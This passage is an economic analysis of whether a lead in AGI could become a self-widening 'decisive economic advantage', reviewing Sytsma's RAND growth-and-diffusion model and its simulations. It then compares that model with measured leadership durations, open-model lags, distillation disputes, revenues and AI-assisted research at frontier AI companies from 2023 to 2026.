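Tobias Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a report for RAND, puts growth and the copying of technology into the same equations, whereas Davidson considered the spread of technology separately from his growth formula. The report models two rival blocs, each a country or a group of allies, with AGI that can do any job a person can. One bloc gets a head start, and the equations determine whether the other catches up.

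Sytsma uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that economic feedback widens until the follower can no longer restore the balance. The term concerns income, unlike Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", which concerns the power to dominate the world. Sytsma leaves open whether a much richer bloc would also get its way politically.

### The three gaps

The technology gap, Δx, measures how much more each unit of labour produces in the leading bloc, whether a person or an AI does the work. The deployment gap, Δz, measures how much further the leader has multiplied its labour with AI. A bloc with nine AI workers per person, each as productive as a human, has ten times the labour of people alone. The hardware gap, Δh, measures how much more capacity the leader has for running AI.

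Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. The gaps change according to three equations:

dΔx/dt = φ + λxΔx + β × (the smaller of Δz and Δh)

dΔz/dt = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ × (the excess of Δz over Δh, if any)

dΔh/dt = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

The technology gap grows as the leader learns from the AI it is running. The deployment gap grows because better AI is worth using more widely, but a shortage of hardware limits this growth. The hardware gap grows because a richer bloc can build more hardware. When the λ terms are negative, copying and competition shrink each gap. With a λ of −0.14, for example, a gap halves in about five years.

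| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λx | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | Effect of the deployment gap on its own growth | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | Effect of the hardware gap on its own growth | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | Learning from deployment | 0 to 1 |
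| ρ | Extra deployment due to better technology | 0 to 1 |
| μ | Extra hardware due to higher income | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | Strength of the hardware limit | 0.1 to 0.9 |

Sytsma based the range for λz on how quickly people adopted smartphones, and the range for λh on how long it takes to build chip factories and data centres. He had no precedent for β and ρ, so he deliberately made their ranges wide.

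The income gap, Δy, follows from the other gaps. If hardware is plentiful and investors quickly supply the factories and machines that a more productive economy can use, Δy = Δx + Δz. A leader with twice the technology and three times the deployment has six times the income per head. If hardware is scarce, Δh replaces Δz. If investment responds slowly, the income gap takes longer to open.

### A temporary lead and one that widens by itself

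The head start lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades. With φ at 0.5, it would make the leader's technology 65% better than the follower's within a year. The follower hasn't caught up when this period ends, so the period's length isn't the same as lead time.

A larger head start makes the gaps larger, but it doesn't determine whether they later shrink or grow. For example, if there is no learning from deployment and λx is −0.14, a twofold technology lead shrinks to 1.4-fold in five years and a fourfold lead to twofold. If λx is +0.14, even a 10% lead grows to 21% in five years and becomes more than fourfold in 20. A positive λx is Sytsma's version of an intelligence explosion, in which the leader's better AI helps it improve faster than the follower can copy.

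A lead can also widen when λx is negative. Suppose hardware is plentiful and the leader has a deployment gap of Δz. Learning adds βΔz a year to the technology gap, while copying removes |λx|Δx. The two balance when

Δx = βΔz / |λx|.

That technology gap encourages more deployment. By the same reasoning, it can support a deployment gap of ρΔx/|λz|. Combining the two steps, the original deployment gap supports one that is βρ/(λxλz) times as large. If this fraction is above 1, each trip around the loop enlarges the gap, much as in Yudkowsky's chain reaction with k above 1. The gap therefore widens by itself when

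βρ > λxλz.

Scarce hardware breaks this loop, because a bloc can't run more AI just by wanting to. But the leader can use its higher income to buy hardware, run more AI on it, learn from that and earn still more. A hardware gap of Δh supports a technology gap of βΔh/|λx|. The income gap is now Δx + Δh, so the hardware gap changes by μ(Δx + Δh) + λhΔh a year and holds steady when

Δh = μΔx / (|λh| − μ).

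Going around this loop enlarges the gap when

βμ > λx(λh + μ).

(This assumes that μ is smaller than |λh|. Otherwise the hardware gap would widen even without a lead in technology.)

A hardware shortage can therefore protect the leader as well as slow it down, since the follower has less income to spend on building the same capacity. In an earlier RAND model, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma likewise found that the rate of investment in computing was one of the best predictors of differences in growth. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe a similar loop that can operate inside a single company, where better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips and data. They think this is clearly happening already.

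### The same settings with plentiful and scarce hardware

In one illustrative case, which Sytsma calls the "stable gap", all three λs are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05.

If hardware is plentiful, βρ is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, which is larger than λxλz at 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, so the gap widens. Once the gaps settle into steady proportions, they double about every five years. The gaps are logarithms, so each doubling squares the leader's advantage. A twofold income lead becomes fourfold after five years, 16-fold after ten and 256-fold after 16.

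If hardware is scarce, βμ is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, and λx(λh + μ) is 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015. The stabilising side is now larger, so the gap closes, but it takes about 32 years to halve. A twofold lead would still be about 1.6-fold after 20 years. With these settings, the deployment gap soon exceeds the hardware gap, so the scarce case applies.

The hardware loop is not far below its threshold here, and raising μ from 0.05 to 0.065 would make the gap widen. But 0.05 is already a high value. Sytsma matches his range for μ to AI infrastructure spending of 0.3% to 10% of GDP, and he puts global spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025 at about $410 billion a year, or 0.4% of world GDP. With μ at 0.004 and the same λs, even the strongest learning in his range would give a βμ of only 0.004, compared with the 0.022 needed for the gap to widen.

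### The 4,000 simulations

Sytsma then ran 4,000 simulations, 500 for each combination of four head starts and two speeds of investment. He drew each uncertain parameter at random from its range, with every value equally likely, and followed the two blocs for 20 years. He used a 100-fold income gap as a marker of extreme dominance. A leader that started level with the follower would reach that gap in 20 years by growing about 26 percentage points a year faster.

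| Head start | Gap closes, fast investment | 100-fold gap by year 20, fast investment | Gap closes, slow investment | 100-fold gap by year 20, slow investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 20.4% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% | 22.2% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% | 20.2% | 58.4% |

In about a fifth of the runs, the two economies converge however long the head start is. With fast investment, making the head start eight times as long raises the share of runs that reach a 100-fold gap by only 16 percentage points. A longer head start makes a widening gap reach 100-fold sooner, but it can't stop a gap from closing if the economies are already converging.

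The other runs diverge without reaching 100-fold, and the leader's income in them averages only 1.3 times the follower's by year 20. (This can't be an ordinary average. Sytsma notes that a 50-fold threshold would add about one percentage point of runs, and those few alone would pull an ordinary average well above 1.3. It may be a median or an average of the logarithms.)

Sytsma counts all of these diverging runs as decisive economic advantages, but a 1.3-fold gap hardly fits his definition. Britain had a lead of that size over the United States in 1870 and had lost it by 1913. When a gap widens this slowly, the follower has decades to change its policy, and the parameters may also change on their own in that time.

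Of the 2,024 runs that reached 100-fold, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx. Reinvestment in hardware drove another 80, and the loop between deployment and learning drove only two. With these ranges, the loop's condition, βρ > λxλz, is met in about 86% of draws in which λx is negative, but the loop is rarely decisive because growing deployment soon reaches the hardware limit.

In a shorter article also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma reports a median of about 10 years to reach 100-fold with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it.

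### What a late intervention by the follower achieves

Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. He took the runs that had ended in a 100-fold gap, restarted them from the point where the gap was fivefold, and changed some parameters to represent a policy.

One policy, full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to advanced chips, supply chains and new infrastructure. Another, ecosystem containment, uses technical standards, purchasing rules and limits on platforms to keep the leader's AI out of other countries. The table gives the share of runs in which each policy prevented a 100-fold gap by year 20.

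| Policy | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed to prevent the gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with self-reinforcing technology and 6.9 years without it. The right-hand column covers only about 80 runs, so its figures are less precise than they look.

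Denial's poor results against self-reinforcing technology depend heavily on the size of the change Sytsma chose. Strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06. A starting value of 0.3, for example, would fall only to 0.24, and the technology gap would still add to its own growth. A policy that stopped the leader from improving its AI would lower λx by much more.

Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. His results support this better in the runs with self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial prevented about 25% of the extreme gaps if it began early. In the other runs, the strength of the denial mattered a great deal, and strong denial worked about equally well across the earlier starting dates.

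A real follower could deny the leader hardware only if it or its allies controlled something the leader needed, such as ASML's chip-making machines. The simulation also assumes that the follower's policy costs it nothing, and it leaves out retaliation.

### How far the results depend on one range

Sytsma drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50. Positive values make up 0.50 of that range's total width of 0.80, so about 62% of the draws assume self-reinforcing technology from the start. None of those runs can converge, because with these ranges a positive λx always makes the equations unstable. Splitting the published totals by the expected number of positive and negative draws gives a clearer picture:

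| Outcome by year 20 | Positive λx, about 2,500 runs | Negative λx, about 1,500 runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gap is closing | 0% | 56% |
| Gap is widening but below 100-fold | 22% | 38% |
| Gap has reached 100-fold | 78% | 5.5% |

The frequencies therefore aren't probabilities of what will happen, and Sytsma doesn't present them as forecasts. Someone who gave self-reinforcing technology a 10% chance would expect a 100-fold gap about 13% of the time, even if they accepted the rest of the model. With a 25% chance, the figure would be about 24%.

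Between 40% and 60% of the simulations reached 100-fold, which is why Sytsma writes in the shorter article that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions". But nearly all of those runs assume a technology lead that keeps reinforcing itself for 20 years, and he acknowledges in his report that the upper part of the range for λx has no historical precedent.

The upper limit comes from a rough calculation. Sytsma starts with Eth and Davidson's estimate that better software doubles the effective computing power of AI every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year. He takes automated research to make this four times as fast, so the extra speed is 3 × 1.4. He then assumes that half of software progress matters for technology in general, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed survives copying:

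0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 = 0.53,

which he rounds down to 0.5.

However, this number is a speed, meaning that the technology gap widens by 0.53 a year whatever its present size. λx is a multiplier applied to the gap's present size, so a λx of 0.53 would widen the gap by about 0.05 a year for a 10% lead and 2.4 a year for a 100-fold lead. The calculation therefore gives little support for the very fast growth that a λx of 0.5 produces once the gap is large.

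Cunningham and colleagues test self-reinforcement more directly by asking whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more staff or computers. A similar condition determines whether a technology gap widens on its own. If a leader improves faster as its technology gets better, it will pull away from a follower with less advanced technology. This condition is harder to meet when the follower can copy the leader.

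Cunningham and colleagues measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Algorithms have to become about 15% more efficient to raise a model's score by one point. They estimate that algorithms have historically improved about as fast as research effort has grown. So for progress to accelerate by itself, a model one point better has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual gain since coding agents appeared is 9%.

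On this evidence, λx was probably still negative in 2026. But the gain has been rising, and the estimate is uncertain. *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors at the AI evaluation organisation METR, calls the calibration "very loose" and says they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Such an acceleration might also do little for the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help with AI research, from the broad abilities that produce most economic output. An AI might become much better at making training programs run faster while barely improving at running a hospital. This can't happen in Sytsma's model, because better technology makes every kind of labour more productive.

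### Twenty years with the same parameters

Sytsma keeps every λ and feedback strength constant for 20 years. The table shows the results of applying his technology equation to a leader that starts 10% ahead. It leaves out deployment and hardware.

| λx | Leader's technology relative to the follower's after 20 years |
| --- | --- |
| −0.1 | 1.01 times |
| 0.1 | 2 times |
| 0.2 | 180 times |
| 0.3 | 50,000 trillion times |
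| 0.5 | A number with more than 900 digits |

No real economy could follow the last two rows. The table also helps explain why so few runs end between 50-fold and 100-fold, because small differences in λx separate modest leads from absurd ones. Sytsma treats the results' insensitivity to the exact threshold as a sign of robustness, but it is largely a product of this runaway growth in the simulation.

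In a footnote, Sytsma says that catch-up might get stronger as the gap grows. Fewer leads would then widen by themselves, and those that did would level off at a very large but finite size. The Nelson–Phelps model has this kind of catch-up. With equal copying rates and a 100-fold gap, copying adds more than 20 times as much to the follower's growth in that model as in Sytsma's. The Nelson–Phelps model may overstate catch-up, since a follower that far behind might not understand enough of the leader's technology to copy it.

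Sytsma notes in an appendix that constant parameters could also understate divergence, because more sophisticated AI might learn more from each use, which would raise β over time. Sytsma also acknowledges that new bottlenecks could appear once old ones are gone.

Cunningham and colleagues expect feedback to vary too. AI may speed up some parts of model training much more than others, and the slow parts would then eventually limit overall progress. They call the result a growth spurt. If a λx of 0.3 lasted only three years, a 10% lead would grow to about 26%, and normal copying could then shrink it.

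*Lossy self-improvement*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, makes a similar case. It predicts that AI will become central to AI development, but that progress will look more linear than exponential because adding computers and agents also adds waste and repetition.

Limits on performance could also narrow some gaps. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) compares "meek" models, whose training budgets stay constant, with models whose budgets grow exponentially. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. On a measure with a maximum score, the well-funded models get near the maximum first, but the meek ones eventually do too. This would matter for a task such as transcribing speech, where nobody can do better than a perfect transcript. It may matter less for science or engineering, which have no obvious maximum.

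### Human labour and trade

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly. If each AI worker is as productive as a person, going from one AI worker per person to 1,000 increases effective labour 500-fold. Extra hardware and deployment therefore remain valuable to the leader no matter how much it already has.

He relaxes this assumption in another appendix and finds that a decisive advantage is still possible. With imperfect substitution, AI labour can have a larger or smaller effect than in the main model while it is scarce, but as it becomes plentiful, its effect approaches its effect under perfect substitution.

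That reply applies only if people and AI can still mostly replace each other. If they are strong complements, the result reverses. Economists measure ease of replacement by the elasticity of substitution, and Sytsma's formula covers values above 1. With a value of 0.5 in the same formula, going from one AI worker per person to 1,000 doesn't quite double effective labour. People and AI could be strong complements if, for example, every large project still needed a human to approve it. AGI would remove this limit by definition, but AI slightly short of AGI might not.

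Sytsma's model is also weak on trade. Both blocs make the same single product, so the leader can produce 100 times as much without lowering its export prices, and the follower gains nothing from cheaper imports.

In *The World Income Distribution*, Acemoglu and Ventura (2002) show that trade can keep countries' relative incomes stable even without copying. A country that builds up capital faster than others produces more of its exports, which lowers their price and the return on further investment. Acemoglu and Ventura estimate that each additional percentage point of growth goes with a fall of about 0.7 percentage points in a country's export prices relative to its import prices. If a leader grew seven points faster than its trading partners, its relative export prices would fall by nearly 5% a year, and its customers abroad would share in the gains.

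In his appendix on limitations, Sytsma accepts that trade could narrow the gaps but adds that it could also widen them. For instance, a follower that can buy good AI cheaply may have less reason to develop its own.

Acemoglu and Ventura's estimate comes from ordinary economies that specialise in different goods. A leader whose AI and robots could make everything at home, as Davidson imagines, wouldn't have to keep exporting more of the same goods. It could use its extra output to build more factories and computers for itself, so falling export prices would slow it much less.

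## How long leads have lasted among AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Sytsma had to guess how quickly a follower catches up, but researchers can measure this for AI companies because well over a hundred released models have results on overlapping sets of tests.

OpenAI's GPT-4 came closer than any later model to being a runaway first mover. According to Epoch AI, it led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days, from its release on March 14, 2023, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. From then until June 2026, 17 models led the index, for a median of about seven weeks each. The longest of those leads, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

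Epoch counts a model as the leader until a later release scores higher, however small the difference. If it counted only statistically significant changes, several leads would be moderately longer. Epoch also recalculates old scores as it adds tests. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by one point. In Epoch's early July edition, GPT-5.5 Pro led again by 0.3 points, but the scores had margins of error about 11 points wide.

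The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the lead as having changed hands 17 times. But OpenAI often overtook its own model, so companies have stayed ahead for much longer than models have. Epoch's dates and scores give these stretches, leaving out two periods of shorter leads:

| Company in the lead | From | Until | Days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | March 14, 2023 | February 29, 2024 | 352 |
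| Anthropic | June 20, 2024 | September 12, 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | September 12, 2024 | March 25, 2025 | 194 |
| OpenAI | June 10, 2025 | November 18, 2025 | 161 |
| Google | November 18, 2025 | December 11, 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | December 11, 2025 | End of June 2026, when the data stop | About 200 |

OpenAI therefore led for about three quarters of the whole period. But its recent leads were often narrow, and in an edition from May, Google was ahead for two weeks in early 2026.

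The index can't include unreleased models. Anthropic used Mythos internally for about four months before releasing it, so a company could be much further ahead than its public models suggest. Its rivals may also have unreleased models, so its true lead could be longer or shorter than the index shows.

### How far behind the open models are

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so a skill stops being exclusive once an open-weight model has it. Epoch AI found that the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

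To measure the lag, Epoch takes the best open model available on a given day and finds the last date on which it would have matched the frontier. On April 20, 2026, for example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score on November 18, 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind when it came out. By May 28, no better open model had appeared, and the lag had grown to more than six months.

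This strict method gives an average lag of six months across all days. The four-month figure comes from a more lenient test, which counts an open model as matching an older closed model if the open model beats it in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data.

The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

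Other comparisons give different lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses another index and measures each open model only on its release day, which leaves out the time users spend waiting for the next open model. On its release day, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4. The lag also depends on the skill tested. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models were about seven months behind on a test of furniture assembly.

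| Who is behind | Measure | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open models, 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch's index | 3 months |
| Open models, January to May 2026 | Epoch's index, lenient test | 4 months |
| Open models, January to May 2026 | Epoch's index, strict test | 6 months |
| Open models | Furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Chinese models since 2023 | Epoch's index | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
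| Open models that run on a home graphics card | Several tests | A year or less |

The figure for Chinese models comes from Epoch AI, which also found that American companies had built every leading model since 2023. The last row also comes from Epoch AI, which concludes that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of ability.

The true lag of open models is probably longer than the index indicates. They tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising scores on the public ones.

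A model with high scores isn't always useful at work either. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025. By August 2026, they thought newer open models could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic rich. If so, open models became much stronger competitors even though their lag on the index grew slightly.

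### DeepSeek-R1 and published methods

DeepSeek's R1 shows how quickly a follower can reproduce a new method. OpenAI released its first reasoning models on September 12, 2024, and showed users only a summary of each model's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage. DeepSeek released R1 about four months later, on January 20, 2025. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics contest, and OpenAI's o1 solved 79.2%. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1, and let anyone download the weights.

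DeepSeek also published its method. It started with an ordinary language model, V3, and gave it problems whose answers a program could check, such as those in mathematics and coding. The model tried each problem several times, and training made it more likely to produce the kinds of answers that scored above its average. The model learned to reason at length without first studying human examples, although DeepSeek later added some examples to make the final model's answers easier to read.

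DeepSeek said turning V3 into R1 cost $294,000. That figure excludes salaries, earlier experiments and the roughly $6 million it reported for V3's final training run, so a newcomer couldn't have built R1 for that amount.

The same paper reports that a smaller model improved more when trained on a stronger model's output, a method called distillation, than when trained by trial and error. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1, to train smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. One of Alibaba's models then solved 72.6% of the contest problems. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error solved only 47%.

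### What the distillation disputes establish

The 800,000 examples came from DeepSeek's own model, so they don't show that DeepSeek trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs. In January 2025, OpenAI told reporters it had evidence that DeepSeek had used its models' outputs for training, but it didn't publish the evidence. DeepSeek later said it had trained V3 on web pages that included some text written by OpenAI's models, but denied training R1 to copy their reasoning. Outsiders can't settle the dispute because DeepSeek hasn't released its training data.

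In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models. The same month, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 150,000 of these to DeepSeek and more than 13 million to MiniMax.

Anthropic took these numbers from its own records, and it alleges, but has not proven, which companies were behind the accounts. Even if it is right, the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the Chinese models gained. DeepSeek's alleged total is less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples in its published experiment, while MiniMax's is 16 times that number. A small number of well-chosen exchanges might still teach a model a lot.

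The documented evidence shows that distillation works and that DeepSeek could describe a working method of its own, but it doesn't show how much of the Chinese companies' progress came from American models. This share matters for predicting future leads because a laboratory could reduce distillation by restricting access to its models but couldn't stop a rival from discovering a similar method independently.

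### Researchers who change employers

People also carry methods between companies. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* notes that former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. In 2026, Anthropic was OpenAI's biggest competitor.

In 2025 Meta hired several prominent OpenAI researchers for a new AI laboratory. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which scored 154.6 on Epoch's index, about the same as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. Meta also had a lot of money and computing power, so the new hires may not fully explain this result.

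### What the two leading companies earned

Anthropic states its revenue in its stock market prospectus. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives $41 million for 2023, $386 million for 2024 and $4.59 billion for 2025. Most of OpenAI's figures come from journalists who spoke to unnamed people or saw investor documents.

The table shows revenue for the first three quarters of 2026. Anthropic's figures for the first two quarters are calculated from its half-year total and reported growth rate. OpenAI's figures come from Asianet Newsable, which attributes them to The Information, a technology news site.

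| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | About $4.8 billion | $5.7 billion | About $10.5 billion |
| Second | About $11.5 billion | $6.7 billion | About $18.2 billion |
| Third | $17 billion | $10 billion | $27 billion |

Anthropic and OpenAI count sales differently. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for Claude, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and records the provider's cut as an expense (Mills 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales. Its annualized revenue was $50 billion in autumn 2026, but investors had seen a figure of $70 billion, calculated using a method like Anthropic's.

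If the same ratio applied to the third quarter, OpenAI's revenue would have been $14 billion by Anthropic's method, and Anthropic's lead would have been about 21% instead of 70%. Anthropic would still have passed OpenAI in the second quarter.

OpenAI was ahead throughout that quarter, at least in the July edition of Epoch's index, but its slightly higher average score didn't bring it most of the sales. Anthropic had concentrated on businesses, which pay for coding and other office tools, while most of ChatGPT's users pay nothing. PYMNTS reports that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users.

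Customers respond quickly when they notice a better product. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September. They then stopped growing in October and November, when GPT-6.2 got a poorer reception, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. Annualized revenue at the end of November was still about $50 billion, nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter.

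### Costs, prices and share of world output

OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter, slightly larger than in the second, according to Business Today's *OpenAI’s revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering*. The company spent more than two dollars for every dollar it took in.

Anthropic was close to breaking even. Its operating loss fell from $8.06 billion in 2025 to $693 million in the first half of 2026. Its net loss for that half was much larger, at $80.7 billion, but this was mostly an accounting effect. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explains that $72.4 billion of it came from financial instruments that investors could convert into shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did these instruments, and the increase was recorded as a loss even though the company didn't spend that money.

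The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers Anthropic profitable because it had operating income in the second quarter and positive cash flow. Mills warns that reported operating profits have left out the cost of paying staff in shares. Either way, the leader's profits so far have been far smaller than its sales.

Competition also pushes prices down. The Straits Times attributes part of OpenAI's recovery to aggressive price cuts, and PYMNTS reports that the company priced a new model for routine work 50% below two others in its range. Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor, told an interviewer that these lower prices were winning OpenAI a growing share of the tokens customers use. If he is right, OpenAI's share of the work is larger than its share of revenue. But cutting prices to win work also passes more of the gains to customers.

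The two companies' combined third-quarter revenue comes to $108 billion at an annual rate, or 0.08% of world output in 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that their combined annual revenue rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and rose another 3.5-fold by August 2026, to $105 billion.

If that rate kept tripling every year, it would reach the size of the current world economy in a little over six years. You and Bye use this calculation to show that either growth slows within about six years or AI changes the entire economy. They don't consider it a reasonable forecast. Part of the growth comes from better models and part from more people using existing ones. Growth from new users would continue for a while even if models stopped improving, but it would slow as companies ran out of new customers.

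### Whether revenue is concentrating

*Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, found fierce competition among the leading makers of large AI models, but also economies of scale that could later favour a few very large companies. A company pays once to train a model and can then serve many customers with it. If training costs $1 billion, that is $100 per customer for a company with 10 million customers and $10 for one with 100 million, so the larger company can charge less.

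Korinek and Vipra worried that one seller might come to dominate the market. They also worried about vertical integration, where one company controls several stages of production, such as the chips, the data centres and the AI itself. A cloud company with its own model could favour that model over those of firms that rent its computers.

If a model costs $1 billion and is the best for only seven weeks, it has to earn about $20 million a day to pay for itself in that time. A company with many loyal customers can keep selling the model after a better one appears, but a smaller rival may not recover its costs. Frequent changes in the lead can therefore drive weaker companies out of the market even while the strongest remain closely matched.

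By 2026, revenue was concentrated in a few companies, but the first mover's share had fallen. Anthropic's share of the two leaders' combined revenue rate rose from roughly a seventh at the end of 2024 to more than three fifths by August 2026. An estimate cited by You and Bye had the whole market for generative AI approaching $200 billion a year, so the two companies had a little over half of it.

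Anthropic also depends on a few large customers. Its top five brought in about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though no customer accounted for more than 10%. Financial Express reports that the company warned such customers could reduce their spending. They may also be able to bargain for lower prices, as long as good alternatives exist.

So far the largest profits have gone to a supplier, Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI. It reported a net profit of about $120 billion for the year to January 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic were losing money. Cloud companies' profits from AI are harder to separate from their other profits.

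Anthropic has been keeping more of what it earns. Computing and infrastructure cost it 201% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% a year later. But its suppliers have protected themselves with long contracts. Thezvi quotes a report that Anthropic must pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion however much it uses. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026), an earlier report on the draft prospectus, put the company's computing commitments at $518 billion, most of which it couldn't cancel.

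These contracts help Anthropic if it stays ahead, because they give it computers that rivals can't rent, but it has to pay even if it falls behind. Google benefits in either case, since it sells computing to Anthropic, owns part of it and competes with it. OpenAI, which has commitments of about $750 billion, is taking a similar risk.

### Signs that AI is speeding up AI research

A lead could last longer if the leader's AI helped it build the next model. According to thezvi, Anthropic's prospectus calls this "closing the loop," describes it as the company's core strategy, and suggests that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning in the prospectus that using AI in its own research could make its models improve faster than its safety work.

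In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The company found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

If the steps of a project happen one after another, and AI instantly finishes the steps that took 26% of the time, the project takes 74% of the original time and goes about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed this way, AI would have to eliminate half the original time. AI could speed up the project more by running many experiments at once or finding better ideas, but scarce computing power would limit the number of experiments.

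There is some evidence from OpenAI too. Epoch AI studied contributors to the public code for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. They completed very demanding pieces of code on about 2% of working days in spring 2025 and about 8% a year later. AI probably helped, but this is one project, and more code doesn't necessarily mean better AI.

AI's help with AI research creates a feedback loop, but a rough estimate by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that in 2026 the loop was still too weak to keep progress accelerating by itself. Even fully automating AI research might not be enough, because each improvement could be harder to find than the last.

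The loop between revenue and computing is also already contributing to progress, according to You and Bye, but investors can fund the follower too. OpenAI said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet after the third quarter, about the same as Anthropic had at the end of June, so lower sales and heavy losses hadn't yet stopped it from competing. The loop would favour the leader much more if investors became unwilling to fund its rivals. By December they had reduced the valuation they would accept for OpenAI.

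### Leads after AI research is automated

Someone who expects a software intelligence explosion could accept all of these measurements and still think they are weak evidence about future leads. These leads occurred when people did most of the research and could take what they knew to another employer. A company whose AI did nearly all the research could keep that AI off the market.

If progress sped up, a lead of the same length would also mean a much larger gap in capability. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, the top score on Epoch's index rose about 11 points in eight and a half months, or roughly 2 points every seven weeks. At ten times that pace, a seven-week lead would equal about 21 points, almost as much as the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

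Followers would have to speed up nearly as much as the leader to stay competitive. They can do this now because they have their own strong models and can often rent the leader's within weeks. Their ability to do it after research was automated would depend on how many companies automated it at about the same time. In 2026 at least three American companies were within a few months of one another, which makes it less likely that one of them would automate research years before the rest. A gap of several months is still possible, and the more extreme scenarios require only that.

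The short leads of recent years offer limited reassurance because nearly all the evidence comes from before AI took over a large part of research. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research as late as February 2026. Older leads were a poor guide even to the next two years. In February 2024, extrapolating from GPT-4 would have suggested that the best model would lead for about a year, but none of the next 17 leading models stayed ahead for even four months.
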